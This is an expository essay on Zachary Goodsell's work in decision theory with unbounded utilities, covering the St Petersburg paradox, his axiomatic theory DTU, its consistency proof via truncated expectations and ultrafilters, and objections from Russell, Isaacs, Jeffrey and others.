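# Zachary Goodsell on decision theory with unbounded utilities

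## What goes wrong when there is no limit on how good an outcome can be?

Decision theory is the study of how value and probability combine to make one gamble better than another. Its standard method multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products and ranks gambles by their totals. This works well as long as there are limits on how good and how bad a result can be. Without those limits, some gambles have an infinite total or no defined total, and principles that look like common sense contradict one another.

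Zachary Goodsell, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, addressed the problem in a short paper in *Analysis*, "A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation" (2021), and then at length in his doctoral dissertation, *Unbounded Utility* (2023). *Noûs* has since published two of the dissertation's chapters, "Decision Theory Unbound" (2024) and "Symmetries of Value" (2026). Another chapter, "Adding Lotteries", appears only in the dissertation.

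### Utility and expected utility

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, specific enough to settle how good it is. Goodsell points out that receiving a thousand ducats is not an outcome in this sense, because a thief might take the ducats or the winner might squander them. A *prospect* is a gamble that yields outcomes with various probabilities. A *simple prospect* has only finitely many possible outcomes.

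An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much a chance of that outcome adds to a prospect's value. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but comparisons between gambles fix everything else. An outcome has utility 2 if a 50% chance of it, and otherwise the zero outcome, is as good as getting an outcome with utility 1 for sure. It has utility 100 if a 1% chance of it, and otherwise the zero outcome, is that good.

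Take a prospect that pays utility 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise pays either 4 or −4, each with probability 1/4. Its expected utility is

(1/4 × 4) + (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × −4) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1,

so it is exactly as good as a sure utility 1. (The dissertation uses the same example and gives the answer as 0, which is a slip.) Simple Expected Utility Theory is the claim that this sum ranks all simple prospects. It follows from the definition of utility together with one assumption, that each possible outcome makes its contribution independently of the others. Expected Utility Theory proper extends the ranking to every prospect with a defined expected utility, including those with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell regards that extension as a further commitment in need of its own argument.

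Utility is *unbounded* when, for any probability, however small, some outcome is so good that this chance of it is better than a sure utility of 1, and likewise on the bad side. Each of these outcomes still has a finite utility, just as every whole number is finite though there is no largest one. An *infinitely* good outcome would be a single outcome so good that any chance of it, however small, would be better than a sure utility of 1. Goodsell sets infinitely good outcomes aside to keep the mathematics manageable, but he doesn't deny that there are any. He also assumes that every real number is the utility of some outcome.

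### The St Petersburg prospect

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the standard example in 1713, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails. If that takes n tosses, the player gets utility 2ⁿ. A "sweetened" version gives the player one extra unit of utility whatever happens.

| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | n | … |
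|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … | 1/2ⁿ | … |
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2ⁿ | … |
| Sweetened St Petersburg | 3 | 5 | 9 | … | 2ⁿ + 1 | … |

The prizes double as fast as the probabilities halve, so every column contributes the same amount to the expected utility of the plain version:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no real number as its total. Assigning it the value ∞ correctly implies that the prospect is better than any finite utility. But the sweetened prospect also gets ∞, so the two are ranked equally even though the sweetened one yields more utility on every possible sequence of tosses. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, observes that a half chance of playing the St Petersburg game also gets the value ∞, as does the game with all its utilities doubled.

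Ord's own remedy is to use the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers with many different infinite and infinitesimal values. In his system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals a particular infinite number, ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Sweetening then adds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, so the sweetened prospect ranks higher. The drawback is that when a sum oscillates, as it does for the alternating St Petersburg prospect, where gains and losses alternate, its hyperreal value can depend on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the numbers. Ord counts a claim as indeterminate when its truth varies with that choice.

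The St Petersburg prospect is also better than each of its possible outcomes. Replacing every prize after the m-th toss with utility 0 leaves a simple prospect with expected utility m. The full St Petersburg prospect is better than this one because it moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones, which always improves a prospect (the principle of Stochastic Dominance). So the St Petersburg prospect is better than a sure utility of m, however large m is. But every prize is finite, so whoever plays is certain to get an outcome worse than the prospect itself. This contradicts an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage labelled P7, which requires a prospect's value to lie within the range of its possible outcomes' values.

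Suppose one sequence of coin tosses determines the outcome of a sweetened St Petersburg prospect, and an independent sequence determines the outcome of a plain one. The sweetened prospect is better. But if you take it and learn its outcome, the utility you get will be finite, so you would then prefer the plain prospect, whose coin nobody has tossed yet. The plain prospect is therefore worse overall, but better given each possible outcome of the sweetened one. Goodsell calls this situation "shocking" and accepts it, which ultimately means giving up a principle called Countable Sure-Thing.

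### Why believe that utility is unbounded?

A natural response to these problems is to say that utility must have limits. Unbounded utility is also hard to believe on other grounds. Suppose humanity's flourishing has utility 1 and our extinction by asteroid has utility 0. If utility is unbounded, some outcome is so good that we ought to give up guaranteed flourishing for a one-in-a-trillion chance of that outcome, with extinction by asteroid otherwise. Goodsell grants that the existence of such outcomes may seem implausible, but argues that denying it is worse.

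The usual argument for unbounded utility ties utility to a quantity with no natural maximum. Early writers on gambling used money, but this is a poor choice because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. The number of happy lives is a better choice. A total utilitarian measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare, so two happy lives are worth twice as much as one, and the total can grow without limit. The argument also works with much weaker assumptions than total utilitarianism. If utility grew only with the square root of the number of happy lives, a hundred times as many lives would be worth ten times the utility, and there would still be no upper limit. One could then construct the St Petersburg prospect by offering 4ⁿ lives instead of 2ⁿ.

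What remains is the view that extra happy lives add less and less, up to a limit. Against it Goodsell uses an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee, who stated it in terms of length of life. Suppose there is such a limit. Then for some number n, a world with n happy lives is already within a tiny amount ε of it. Compare two prospects:

- *Chocolate* is a fifty-fifty gamble. On one side there is a single happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On the other, 100n people are born, 99n of them die painlessly as babies, and n live happily.
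- *No Chocolate* is also fifty-fifty. On one side is the same single person without the bar. On the other, all 100n people live happily.

On a scale where the solitary life has utility 0 and the chocolate bar raises it to 1, choosing Chocolate adds half a unit of expected utility, from the even chance of the bar. Choosing No Chocolate adds at most ε/2, because the n survivors had already brought utility to within ε of the limit. Simple Expected Utility Theory therefore implies that Chocolate is better. Goodsell finds it ridiculous that an even chance of a chocolate bar should outweigh an equal chance of saving 99n lives.

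A defender of the cap can't dispute the arithmetic, only Goodsell's judgment about the case. That judgment is easy to share if n is a few billion. But if the cap is very high, n may be too many people for anyone to have reliable intuitions about. Even so, the example seems to me a stronger objection to the cap than the asteroid trade, because it involves only even odds, not tiny probabilities.

Goodsell's 2021 paper argues against another popular way of defending unbounded utility, which starts from what a prospect offers each person. It uses principles such as Ex Ante Pareto, on which a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall. The paper argues against a weaker principle, Anteriority, which says that two prospects are equally good if they give each possible person the same chance of existing and the same chances of each level of welfare. Imagine two endless lists of possible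 people, all of whom would have the same level of welfare, and suppose that adding two such people makes the world better or worse. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, taking n tosses, and then tosses once more. In one prospect, the last toss decides whether the first 2ⁿ people on list I or the first 2ⁿ on list J come to exist. In the other, it decides whether both groups come to exist or neither does. Every possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so Anteriority implies that the prospects are equally good. But the first prospect gives a 1/2 chance of two extra people, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on, while the second gives a 1/2 chance of none and the same chances of four, eight, and so on. If it does not matter which people exist, the only difference is a 1/2 chance of two people in one prospect and of none in the other, so by Stochastic Dominance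 the prospects cannot be equally good. Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false, which undermines arguments for unbounded utility that rest on it or on Ex Ante Pareto. The dissertation's case for unbounded utility therefore avoids the principle by using the chocolate argument, which compares whole worlds.

In the paper, Goodsell proposes a restricted principle, Finite Anteriority, which covers only prospects where finitely many people have any chance of existing. He asserts without proof that it is consistent with his other assumptions. In a postscript in his dissertation, he argues for this in one important case, where each person's utility has a ceiling and a floor. Finite Anteriority then holds if overall utility is the sum of individual utilities, and overall utility can still be unbounded because the number of people is unbounded. The argument also works when individual utilities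 are unbounded, provided the principle applies only to prospects in which each person's utility has an expectation.

An example from the original paper shows why some such proviso is needed. Suppose Ann and Bob get the same St Petersburg payoff, 2ⁿ each. Alternatively, one of them gets 2 and the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹, with a fair coin deciding who gets which. Each of them faces a St Petersburg prospect either way, but the alternative always adds exactly 2 to their total. If totals are what matter, the alternative is better, and Finite Anteriority is wrong about the case. In the postscript, Goodsell also concedes that if infinite populations are possible, an infinite number of happy people ought to be better than any finite utility. His axiomatic theory, DTU, doesn't allow for such an outcome, and he leaves fixing this to later work.

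### Two ways of avoiding the problem

One response is to require that utilities have an upper and a lower bound. Goodsell traces this response to Daniel Bernoulli and counts Savage and Russell and Isaacs (2020) among its defenders. It is attractive because every prospect then has a finite expected utility and all of Savage's axioms can be kept. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs also object to the preferences that produce the paradox. They argue that people with these preferences cannot give the St Petersburg prospect any value that an outcome could have, and that they behave oddly in other ways, such as paying to avoid information. In the two-coin case, for example, if you hold the sweetened prospect and know that learning its result will make you swap it for the plain one, you have a reason to pay not to learn it.

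Goodsell accepts that unbounded utility has these effects, but he replies that a cap has worse consequences, because anyone who accepts one must treat 99n lives as mattering very little once enough others are safe. Ord similarly objects that a cap changes how we rank options even in finite cases, where unbounded utility caused no problems. Diminishing returns alone do not produce a cap, as the square-root example shows, because utility can grow more and more slowly and still exceed any limit.

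The other response leaves utility unbounded but denies that any single gamble has unbounded payoffs. Richard Jeffrey wrote in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* that anyone offering the St Petersburg game "is a liar", because he is "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Jeffrey thought the same answer applied if the prizes were happy years of life instead of money, since nobody can guarantee such prizes on the toss of a coin.

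Goodsell answers that the bookmaker doesn't have to be certain to pay. The chance that he pays can shrink towards zero as the debt grows, so long as it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose he pays a debt of 2ⁿ with probability 1/n, and pays nothing otherwise. The expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows past every finite number. (With probability 1/n², the sum would converge.) The problem remains even if the whole story is far-fetched. If you give even a one in a billion chance to there being a god who runs the game honestly, the sum is one billionth plus one billionth plus one billionth, without end. Jeffrey could rule such prospects out only by showing that the expected number of happy lives is always well defined, and Goodsell sees no more reason to assume this than to assume that the expected mass of gold in the universe is well defined. He does not claim to have shown that either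 is undefined. Whether our actions ever have undefined expected utility is partly a question for physics, and he thinks decision theory should not depend on the answer.

Frank Hong and Martin Smith try to reach Jeffrey's conclusion without appealing to physics. As Goodsell reports their view, whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and the agent always knows upper and lower limits on what a prospect might yield. For instance, you know that a fair coin will not land heads a hundred times in a row. The probability of that run is therefore exactly 0 rather than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the St Petersburg prospect no longer has infinitely many payoffs with positive probability.

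Goodsell rejects both premises. Even if you know in advance that the hundred heads will not come, you know it better once you have seen tails on the third toss, which is hard to explain if the probability was already 1. He also considers a dart thrown at a board. If there are finitely many points such that the dart has probability 1 of hitting one of them, then it would be right to stake everything you have against a chocolate bar on its doing so, which is absurd. Otherwise the board contains infinitely many separate regions, each with a positive probability of being hit. Now suppose a gamble gives you a prize whose utility is 1 divided by the probability of the region the dart lands in. Each region contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Hong and Smith would need to show that nobody could face this gamble, and Goodsell sees no reason why knowledge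 about darts should match the prizes that depend on them in the way this would require.

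## Which dominance principles can be kept?

*Decision Theory Unbound* (2024) opens with two gambles on an endless series of tosses of a single coin. The *first-toss* prospect is the ordinary St Petersburg prospect, which pays 2ⁿ if the first tails comes on toss n. The *second-toss* prospect ignores the first toss and pays 2ⁿ if the next tails comes on toss n + 1. In the table, a stroke separates the first toss from the others.

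| Tosses | T/T | H/T | T/HT | H/HT | … | T/n more | H/n more | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | … | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | … |
| First-toss | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | … | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | … |
| Second-toss | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | … | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | … |

Both prospects have a 1/2 chance of yielding 2, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on. It shouldn't matter which toss the counting starts from, so the prospects seem equally good.

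But suppose you learn that, after the first toss, tails took n more tosses. The second-toss prospect then pays 2ⁿ for certain. The first-toss prospect is an even chance of 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is worth (2 + 2ⁿ⁺¹)/2 = 2ⁿ + 1, one unit more than the second-toss prospect for every n. You know in advance that you will prefer the first-toss prospect whatever number you learn, so it seems you should prefer it already. Goodsell presents this as a version of the two-envelope paradox, which he credits to Barry Nalebuff (1989).

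### Seven assumptions that cannot all be true

Goodsell derives the contradiction from seven assumptions, the first four of which are Savage's. They involve comparing prospects *given* an event, which means setting the prospects' utilities outside the event to 0 and comparing the results.

- **Preordering.** Every prospect is at least as good as itself, and if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
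- **Totality.** Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Prospect Richness.** Every way of assigning outcomes to sequences of tosses corresponds to a prospect.
- **Sure-Thing.** If two prospects are equally good given some event, their ranking depends only on what happens if the event does not occur.
- **Unbounded Utility.** Every real number is the utility of some outcome.
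- **Stochastic Equivalence.** Prospects that give the same probabilities to the same levels of value are equally good.
- **Countable Sure-Thing.** Divide the cases into cells, possibly infinitely many, each with a positive probability. If p is at least as good as q given every cell, then p is at least as good as q. If p is also better given some cell, then p is better.

Most of these principles have opponents. Savage rejected Unbounded Utility, as do Russell and Isaacs. Jeffrey's reply to the St Petersburg paradox amounts to rejecting Prospect Richness, since he allowed the outcomes but not the gamble. Lara Buchak and Nicholas J. J. Smith depart from Sure-Thing. Mark Colyvan, Kenny Easwaran, Luc Lauwers and Christopher Meacham accept that some prospects cannot be ranked against each other, contrary to Totality. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane give up Stochastic Equivalence,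 as do Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne in joint work. John Broome suggested that the mistake is the step from "better given each n" to "better", and Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, Franz Dietrich and Christian List, and Meacham agree. Goodsell develops this diagnosis into a full theory.

Goodsell restricts Totality and Stochastic Equivalence to simple prospects whose possible outcomes are all comparable, and still derives a contradiction. The usual doubts about these principles concern prospects with infinitely many outcomes or with incomparable outcomes, so they don't make rejecting either principle a less drastic solution.

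The argument uses a new coin, also tossed endlessly, with its own St Petersburg prospect. Let Mₙ be the event that at least one of the coins takes exactly n tosses to land tails and neither takes longer. Given M₂, for example, the coins took 1 and 2 tosses, or 2 and 1, or 2 and 2. Either coin's St Petersburg prospect then pays 4 with probability 3/5 and 2 with probability 2/5. Given any Mₙ, the first-toss prospect and the new one have finitely many possible outcomes, with identical probabilities, so even the restricted principle implies that they are equally good given Mₙ. By Countable Sure-Thing, they are then equally good overall. The same reasoning, leaving out the old coin's first toss, shows that the second-toss prospect is also as good as the new one. So the first-toss and second-toss prospects are equally good. But Countable Sure-Thing still implies, as before, that the first-toss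 prospect is better. Both sides of the contradiction now rely mainly on Countable Sure-Thing, which makes it much more natural to doubt that principle than Totality or Stochastic Equivalence.

### The theory DTU

Goodsell's theory DTU (for "Decision Theory with Unbounded utility") drops Countable Sure-Thing and keeps the other six assumptions, but strengthens Stochastic Equivalence to *Stochastic Dominance*. Under Stochastic Dominance, a prospect p is at least as good as a prospect q if, for every outcome o, p is at least as likely as q to yield something better than o. If p is also strictly more likely to do so for some o, then p is better than q. DTU also adds *Archimedean Outcomes*, the simplifying assumption that every outcome has a real number as its utility. The axioms of DTU are Preordering, Totality, Prospect Richness, Sure-Thing, Unbounded Utility, Archimedean Outcomes and Stochastic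 Dominance.

Under these principles, only the probabilities of the various utilities matter, so ranking prospects reduces to ranking probability distributions over the real numbers. Sure-Thing then becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of *Independence*, which is that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A slight variation on their classic theorem yields Simple Expected Utility Theory. DTU also implies *Statewise Dominance*: if p is certain to turn out at least as well as q, it is at least as good, and if it also has a positive chance of turning out better, it is better. The first half follows from Stochastic Dominance, because whenever q yields something better than a given outcome o, so does p, which makes p at least as likely as q to yield something better than o.

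None of these principles generates the paradox. Statewise Dominance doesn't apply to the two prospects, because each pays more than the other on some sequences. Stochastic Dominance implies that they are equally good. Sure-Thing lets us divide the cases only finitely many times, and such a division shows where the reasoning behind Countable Sure-Thing goes wrong.

Separate off the cases in which tails takes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n more tosses, and lump all the longer runs together. In each separate case the first-toss prospect is better by one unit. In the lump, the second-toss prospect pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/2, 2ⁿ⁺² with probability 1/4, and so on. The first-toss prospect has exactly the same chances of 2ⁿ⁺² and every higher prize, but where the second-toss prospect has a 1/2 chance of 2ⁿ⁺¹, it has a 1/2 chance of 2. By Stochastic Dominance it is worse there. Weighting by probability,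 its advantage in the separate cases comes to

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ,

and its disadvantage in the lump comes to

1/2ⁿ × 1/2 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

However many cases n we separate off, the lump contains a loss that balances all the gains. With n = 3, for instance, both are 7/8. Under Countable Sure-Thing, we separate off every case, so no lump remains and we count all the gains without the loss.

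In a 2004 paper on infinite decisions, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded more broadly that in infinite cases "rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". Goodsell accepts this if it only means that Countable Sure-Thing fails. If it also means giving up Statewise or Stochastic Dominance, he considers it an overreaction because DTU keeps both, and Dietrich and List's work had already suggested that it was an overreaction.

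### Proving that DTU is consistent

This reply works only if DTU contains no hidden contradiction of its own. To prove that it doesn't, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies all the axioms. (The proof takes ordinary mathematics for granted.)

The construction uses *truncated expectations*. Choose a cutoff t, lower every utility above t to t, raise every utility below −t to −t, and take the expected utility of the result. This is always a definite number, because no utility is now further than t from zero. With t = 8, the St Petersburg prospect and the version with one extra unit get

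- plain: (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 8) = 4
- sweetened: (1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 8) = 4.75.

The last term in each sum covers all the prizes of 8 or more, which have a combined probability of 1/4. With t = 16 the numbers are 5 and 5.875, and the gap approaches a full unit as t grows. (A footnote in the dissertation prints an integral that drops the prizes beyond the cutoff instead of lowering them to it. At t = 8 that formula gives 3 for the plain prospect and 2.75 for the sweetened one, which would violate Stochastic Dominance. The definition in the main text is the right one.)

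Now rank p at least as high as q if, from some cutoff onwards, p's truncated expectation is always at least as great as q's. This ranking has the properties that the proof needs:

- It is transitive. If p is at least as high as q beyond one cutoff, and q at least as high as r beyond another, then p is at least as high as r beyond the larger of the two.
- It agrees with Simple Expected Utility Theory, because a large enough cutoff leaves a simple prospect unchanged.
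- It satisfies Independence, because the truncated expectation of a mixture is the same mixture of the truncated expectations.
- It satisfies Stochastic Dominance. Moving probability to better outcomes never lowers a truncated expectation, and it raises every one whose cutoff is large enough for the move to show.

The ranking does not satisfy Totality. The alternating St Petersburg prospect pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its truncated expectation is −1/3 when t is 4, 16 or 64, and −2/3 when t is 8, 32 or 128. It keeps swinging between these values as t grows and never settles above or below −1/2, so the ranking does not compare the prospect with a sure utility of −1/2. So far, Goodsell has shown the consistency of a weaker theory, DU, which requires Totality only for simple prospects with comparable outcomes.

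He ranks the remaining pairs using an *ultrafilter*, which classifies every set of cutoffs as either "large" or "small". Exactly one of a set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set containing a large set is large, and no bounded set is large. One prospect ranks at least as high as another if its truncated expectation is at least as great on a large set of cutoffs. For any two prospects, either the cutoffs where the first has at least as great a truncated expectation form a large set or the remaining cutoffs do, so one prospect always ranks at least as high as the other. The overlap condition keeps the ranking transitive, and the other axioms hold for similar reasons as before.

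Different ultrafilters can give different rankings. Some put the alternating prospect above −1/2 and others put it below, so both rankings are consistent with DTU. The cutoffs needn't be symmetrical either. If we cut gains off at 4t and losses at −t, all the axioms still hold, but a prospect with equal chances of St Petersburg gains and losses gets the value 1 instead of 0. Truncated expectation is therefore used to prove consistency, and DTU does not include it as a rule for valuing prospects.

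### Is Totality worth having?

Goodsell credits this proof strategy to Lauwers, who used it for weaker sets of axioms in *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (2016). The strategy is limited in that nobody can explicitly construct the complete ranking, which is what the title refers to. In *Infinite Lotteries, large and small sets* (2017), Lauwers proved a related result about a class of objects that generalises ultrafilters of this kind. Proving that such objects exist requires something like the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to specify them.

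This makes Totality less useful to somebody with a decision to make, though it could still be true, since a ranking could exist without anyone being able to write it down. DTU implies that the alternating prospect is better than −1/2, worse, or equally good, but gives no way of finding out which. Someone who thinks that facts about value must be specifiable, at least in principle, has a reason to accept DU but not DTU.

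Goodsell argues that Totality's consistency with the other axioms matters even to people who reject Totality. Many of them treat the other axioms as conditions on coherent preferences. It is plausible that someone with coherent but incomplete preferences could always settle a missing comparison either way without becoming incoherent. If so, they could continue until their preferences were complete. This would be impossible if Totality contradicted the other axioms.

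### Does Stochastic Dominance have counterexamples?

Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* challenges Stochastic Dominance too, using the example of a writer choosing between two cafés. She wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, but she doesn't regard either as better than the other, or the two as equally good. The first café offers both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she gets neither. The second has a 1/3 chance of both, a 1/3 chance of coffee alone and a 1/3 chance of atmosphere alone. The usual test compares the chances of getting something at least as good as each possible outcome. For coffee alone, that chance is 2/3 at either café, and the same is true for atmosphere alone. The first café has the higher chance of both, and each café is certain to be at least as good as nothing. The test therefore ranks the first café as at least as good as the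 second, even though it is clearly the worse choice if a wasted day would be bad enough.

Russell's other counterexample has uncountably many circles of Heaven and of Hell. For each circle, a person certain to go to Hell and a person certain to go to Heaven have the same probability of doing at least that well. The usual test therefore ranks damnation at least as high as salvation.

Neither case affects DTU, because DTU gives every outcome a real-valued utility. The café example needs outcomes that cannot be compared, and the other needs an ordering of outcomes too long and intricate for real numbers to represent. Russell explains that for real-valued outcomes, the usual form of Stochastic Dominance follows from Stochastic Equivalence and the principle that a prospect certain to turn out at least as well is at least as good. The problem could return if someone extended DTU to infinite populations,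 because some ways of comparing endless series of generations produce orderings too complicated for real numbers to represent, as Russell points out. Russell repairs Stochastic Dominance by comparing how likely each prospect is to produce an outcome in a given set, for every set that includes everything better than any of its members. In the café case, one such set contains every outcome except the wasted day, and choosing the second café is certain to lead to an outcome in that set.

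### The case for keeping Countable Sure-Thing

The most serious challenge to DTU comes from Russell and Isaacs, who think that the principle Goodsell drops is as well supported as ones he keeps. They imagine Lin, who values money linearly without limit and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, for the same gamble on a different coin, and to add $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50. Ticket B plus $50 seems better than ticket A, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home with A minus $50. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so following her preferences at each step was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

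If utility is linear in money, DTU ranks these options exactly as Lin does. Foreseeing her own change of mind wouldn't help her. In a variant that Russell and Isaacs describe, someone who plans ahead pays $50 to avoid hearing how a gamble turned out. She could resolve in advance to make the swap and do so whatever she learned, but they think this gives up on using decision theory to guide her later choice.

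Russell and Isaacs then point out that decision theorists use this sort of story to defend the ordinary Sure-Thing principle. People who violate it can also choose a strategy that is certain to do worse than another, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more. Russell and Isaacs argue that if these are good reasons to accept Sure-Thing, they are equally good reasons to accept Countable Sure-Thing. The only difference is that there are infinitely many things you might learn instead of finitely many, and that is not unusual.

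They also reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who give two reasons for tolerating dominated choices. First, when infinitely many options are available, each may be worse than some other, so choosing a dominated one is no fault. But Lin could have stayed at home, which no option dominates. Second, people cannot control their future selves, so a series of reasonable choices may lead to a loss. But if this excuses Lin, it equally excuses people who violate the ordinary Sure-Thing principle, so it cannot justify keeping one principle without the other.

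How much this damages DTU depends on why one accepts Sure-Thing. Someone who accepts it because violating it leads to foreseeable losses has the same reason to accept Countable Sure-Thing, and should find DTU unstable. Goodsell's discussion of expected utility suggests a different reason, namely that each possible outcome contributes to a prospect's value independently of the others. This lets us set aside any finite number of contributions, but not infinitely many at once, and the calculation with the lump shows how much that difference can matter.

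Keeping Countable Sure-Thing also has a drawback. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, works out the resulting theory. Utilities become sequences of bounded real numbers, possibly infinitely long, which we compare at the first place where they differ, as in a dictionary. Some outcomes can then be infinitely better than others. For example, a trip to the aquarium could be so much better than a trip to the park that any extra chance of the aquarium outweighs every consideration about the park. But there can be no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. This rules out unbounded utility, and with it the judgment that the value of saving lives always grows in proportion to the number saved.

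Russell and Isaacs are uneasy about this consequence, writing, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They find it hard to fault someone who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently long life, and even harder when the chance is of saving large numbers of people from harm.

Goodsell also explicitly leaves open the choice between unbounded utility and Countable Sure-Thing. His paper shows that unbounded utility is compatible with the rest of orthodox decision theory, including Totality and Stochastic Dominance, but it does not show that utility is unbounded or that Countable Sure-Thing is false. He grants that Countable Sure-Thing is extremely tempting, and replies only that its failure may be another surprising feature of the infinite rather than an impossibility.

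## How far can expected value be extended to gambles that lack one?

DTU ranks every pair of prospects, but its axioms often don't determine which ranks higher. Goodsell considers adding two kinds of principle that would settle many of these cases: a continuity principle for prospects that approach a limit, and a pair of symmetry principles about stretching, shifting and negating payoffs.

### Continuity and the status of expected utility

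Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms included an *Archimedean principle*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. It implies that every prospect is as good as some outcome. DTU drops the principle because the St Petersburg prospect is a counterexample. Let p be that prospect, q a sure utility of 1 and r a sure utility of 0. Even a one-in-a-million chance of p, with 0 otherwise, is better than q, because p is better than a sure utility of a million. The same reasoning applies to any smaller chance of p, so every mixture that includes p is better than q, while r alone is worse. Russell and Isaacs hold this feature against unbounded utility.

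Without the Archimedean principle, DTU also fails to settle some much tamer cases, such as a prospect that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, but it has infinitely many possible payoffs, so Simple Expected Utility Theory doesn't apply to it. Lowering every payoff above a whole number t to t gives a simple prospect with expected utility 2 − 2/2ᵗ, which approaches 2 as t grows. By Stochastic Dominance, the full prospect is better than each of these simple prospects, so it is better than every utility below 2. But DTU does not imply that it is as good as 2. The expected utilities of the simple prospects are all below 2, so the ranking that Goodsell uses to prove DTU consistent places the full prospect below a sure 2. Another ranking, which ignores any difference that shrinks to zero as t grows, places it level with 2. DTU therefore neither implies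 Full Expected Utility Theory nor rules it out.

In *Decision Theory Unbound*, Goodsell argues against accepting full Expected Utility Theory, concluding that it should look "very dubious". The Sure-Thing principle lets us separate off one possible payoff at a time and count its contribution, which gives the expected utility of a simple prospect after finitely many steps. To value a prospect with infinitely many payoffs, we would have to add up all the contributions at once. The obvious principle to justify this is Countable Sure-Thing, which anyone who accepts unbounded utility must reject.

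"Symmetries of Value", by contrast, introduces *L1 Continuity*. Under this principle, if every prospect in a sequence is at least as good as q, and their expected difference from some limit shrinks to zero, then the limit is also at least as good as q. Goodsell calls this a "very natural addition" to DTU, and it restores Expected Utility Theory in full. In the example, suppose the payoffs are lowered to t and 2/2ᵗ is then added to every payoff. Each resulting prospect is simple and has expected utility exactly 2, so it is as good as a sure 2. As t grows, these prospects converge to the full prospect, which must then be at least as good as 2. Continuity applies to "at most as good" in the same way, so the full prospect is worth exactly 2. The dissertation contains both passages, but the later one doesn't answer the earlier doubt, and Goodsell says in the introduction that the dissertation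 will remain neutral on Expected Utility Theory.

The doubt is weaker against L1 Continuity than against Countable Sure-Thing. With the first-toss and second-toss prospects, the expected loss in the lump grew towards a full unit, but L1 Continuity lets us disregard a remainder only if its expected size shrinks to zero. L1 Continuity is also consistent with DTU, unlike Countable Sure-Thing.

### The affine symmetry principles

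Goodsell's *affine symmetry principles* apply to all prospects, with or without expected utilities.

- **Positive Affine Invariance.** Multiplying all the payoffs of two prospects by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them all, does not change which prospect is better.
- **Negative Affine Anti-Invariance.** If the multiplier is negative, the ranking of the two prospects reverses.

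The special case in which we simply negate every payoff is called Reflection Anti-Invariance. (The manuscript's formula for it omits the reversal, which is a misprint.)

The symmetry principles concern replacing outcomes with other outcomes. They are easy to confuse with the familiar point that utility has no fixed zero or unit, which concerns only how outcomes are labeled. Replacing outcomes is more like heating water than converting its temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Goodsell imagines four outcomes called Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven, where Coal is a quarter of the way from Death to Heaven and Cake is halfway. Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia are closer together but spaced in the same proportions. Positive Affine Invariance implies that gambles over the second set rank in the same order as the corresponding gambles over the first.

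For prospects with expected utilities, this follows from Expected Utility Theory. For others it is a new commitment, as the alternating St Petersburg prospect shows. Its truncated expectation swings between −1/3 (at cutoffs of 4, 16, 64 and so on) and −2/3 (at 8, 32 and so on). An ultrafilter that counts the set 4, 16, 64, … as large ranks the prospect above −1/2. If every payoff is doubled, cutting off the new prospect at 16 gives twice the result of cutting off the original at 8, which is −4/3. The same value recurs at 64 and so on, so the ultrafilter ranks the doubled prospect below −1. DTU permits ranking the original above −1/2 and its double below −1, but Positive Affine Invariance forbids it. Goodsell proves that every complete ranking he builds from ultrafilters violates the principle somewhere.

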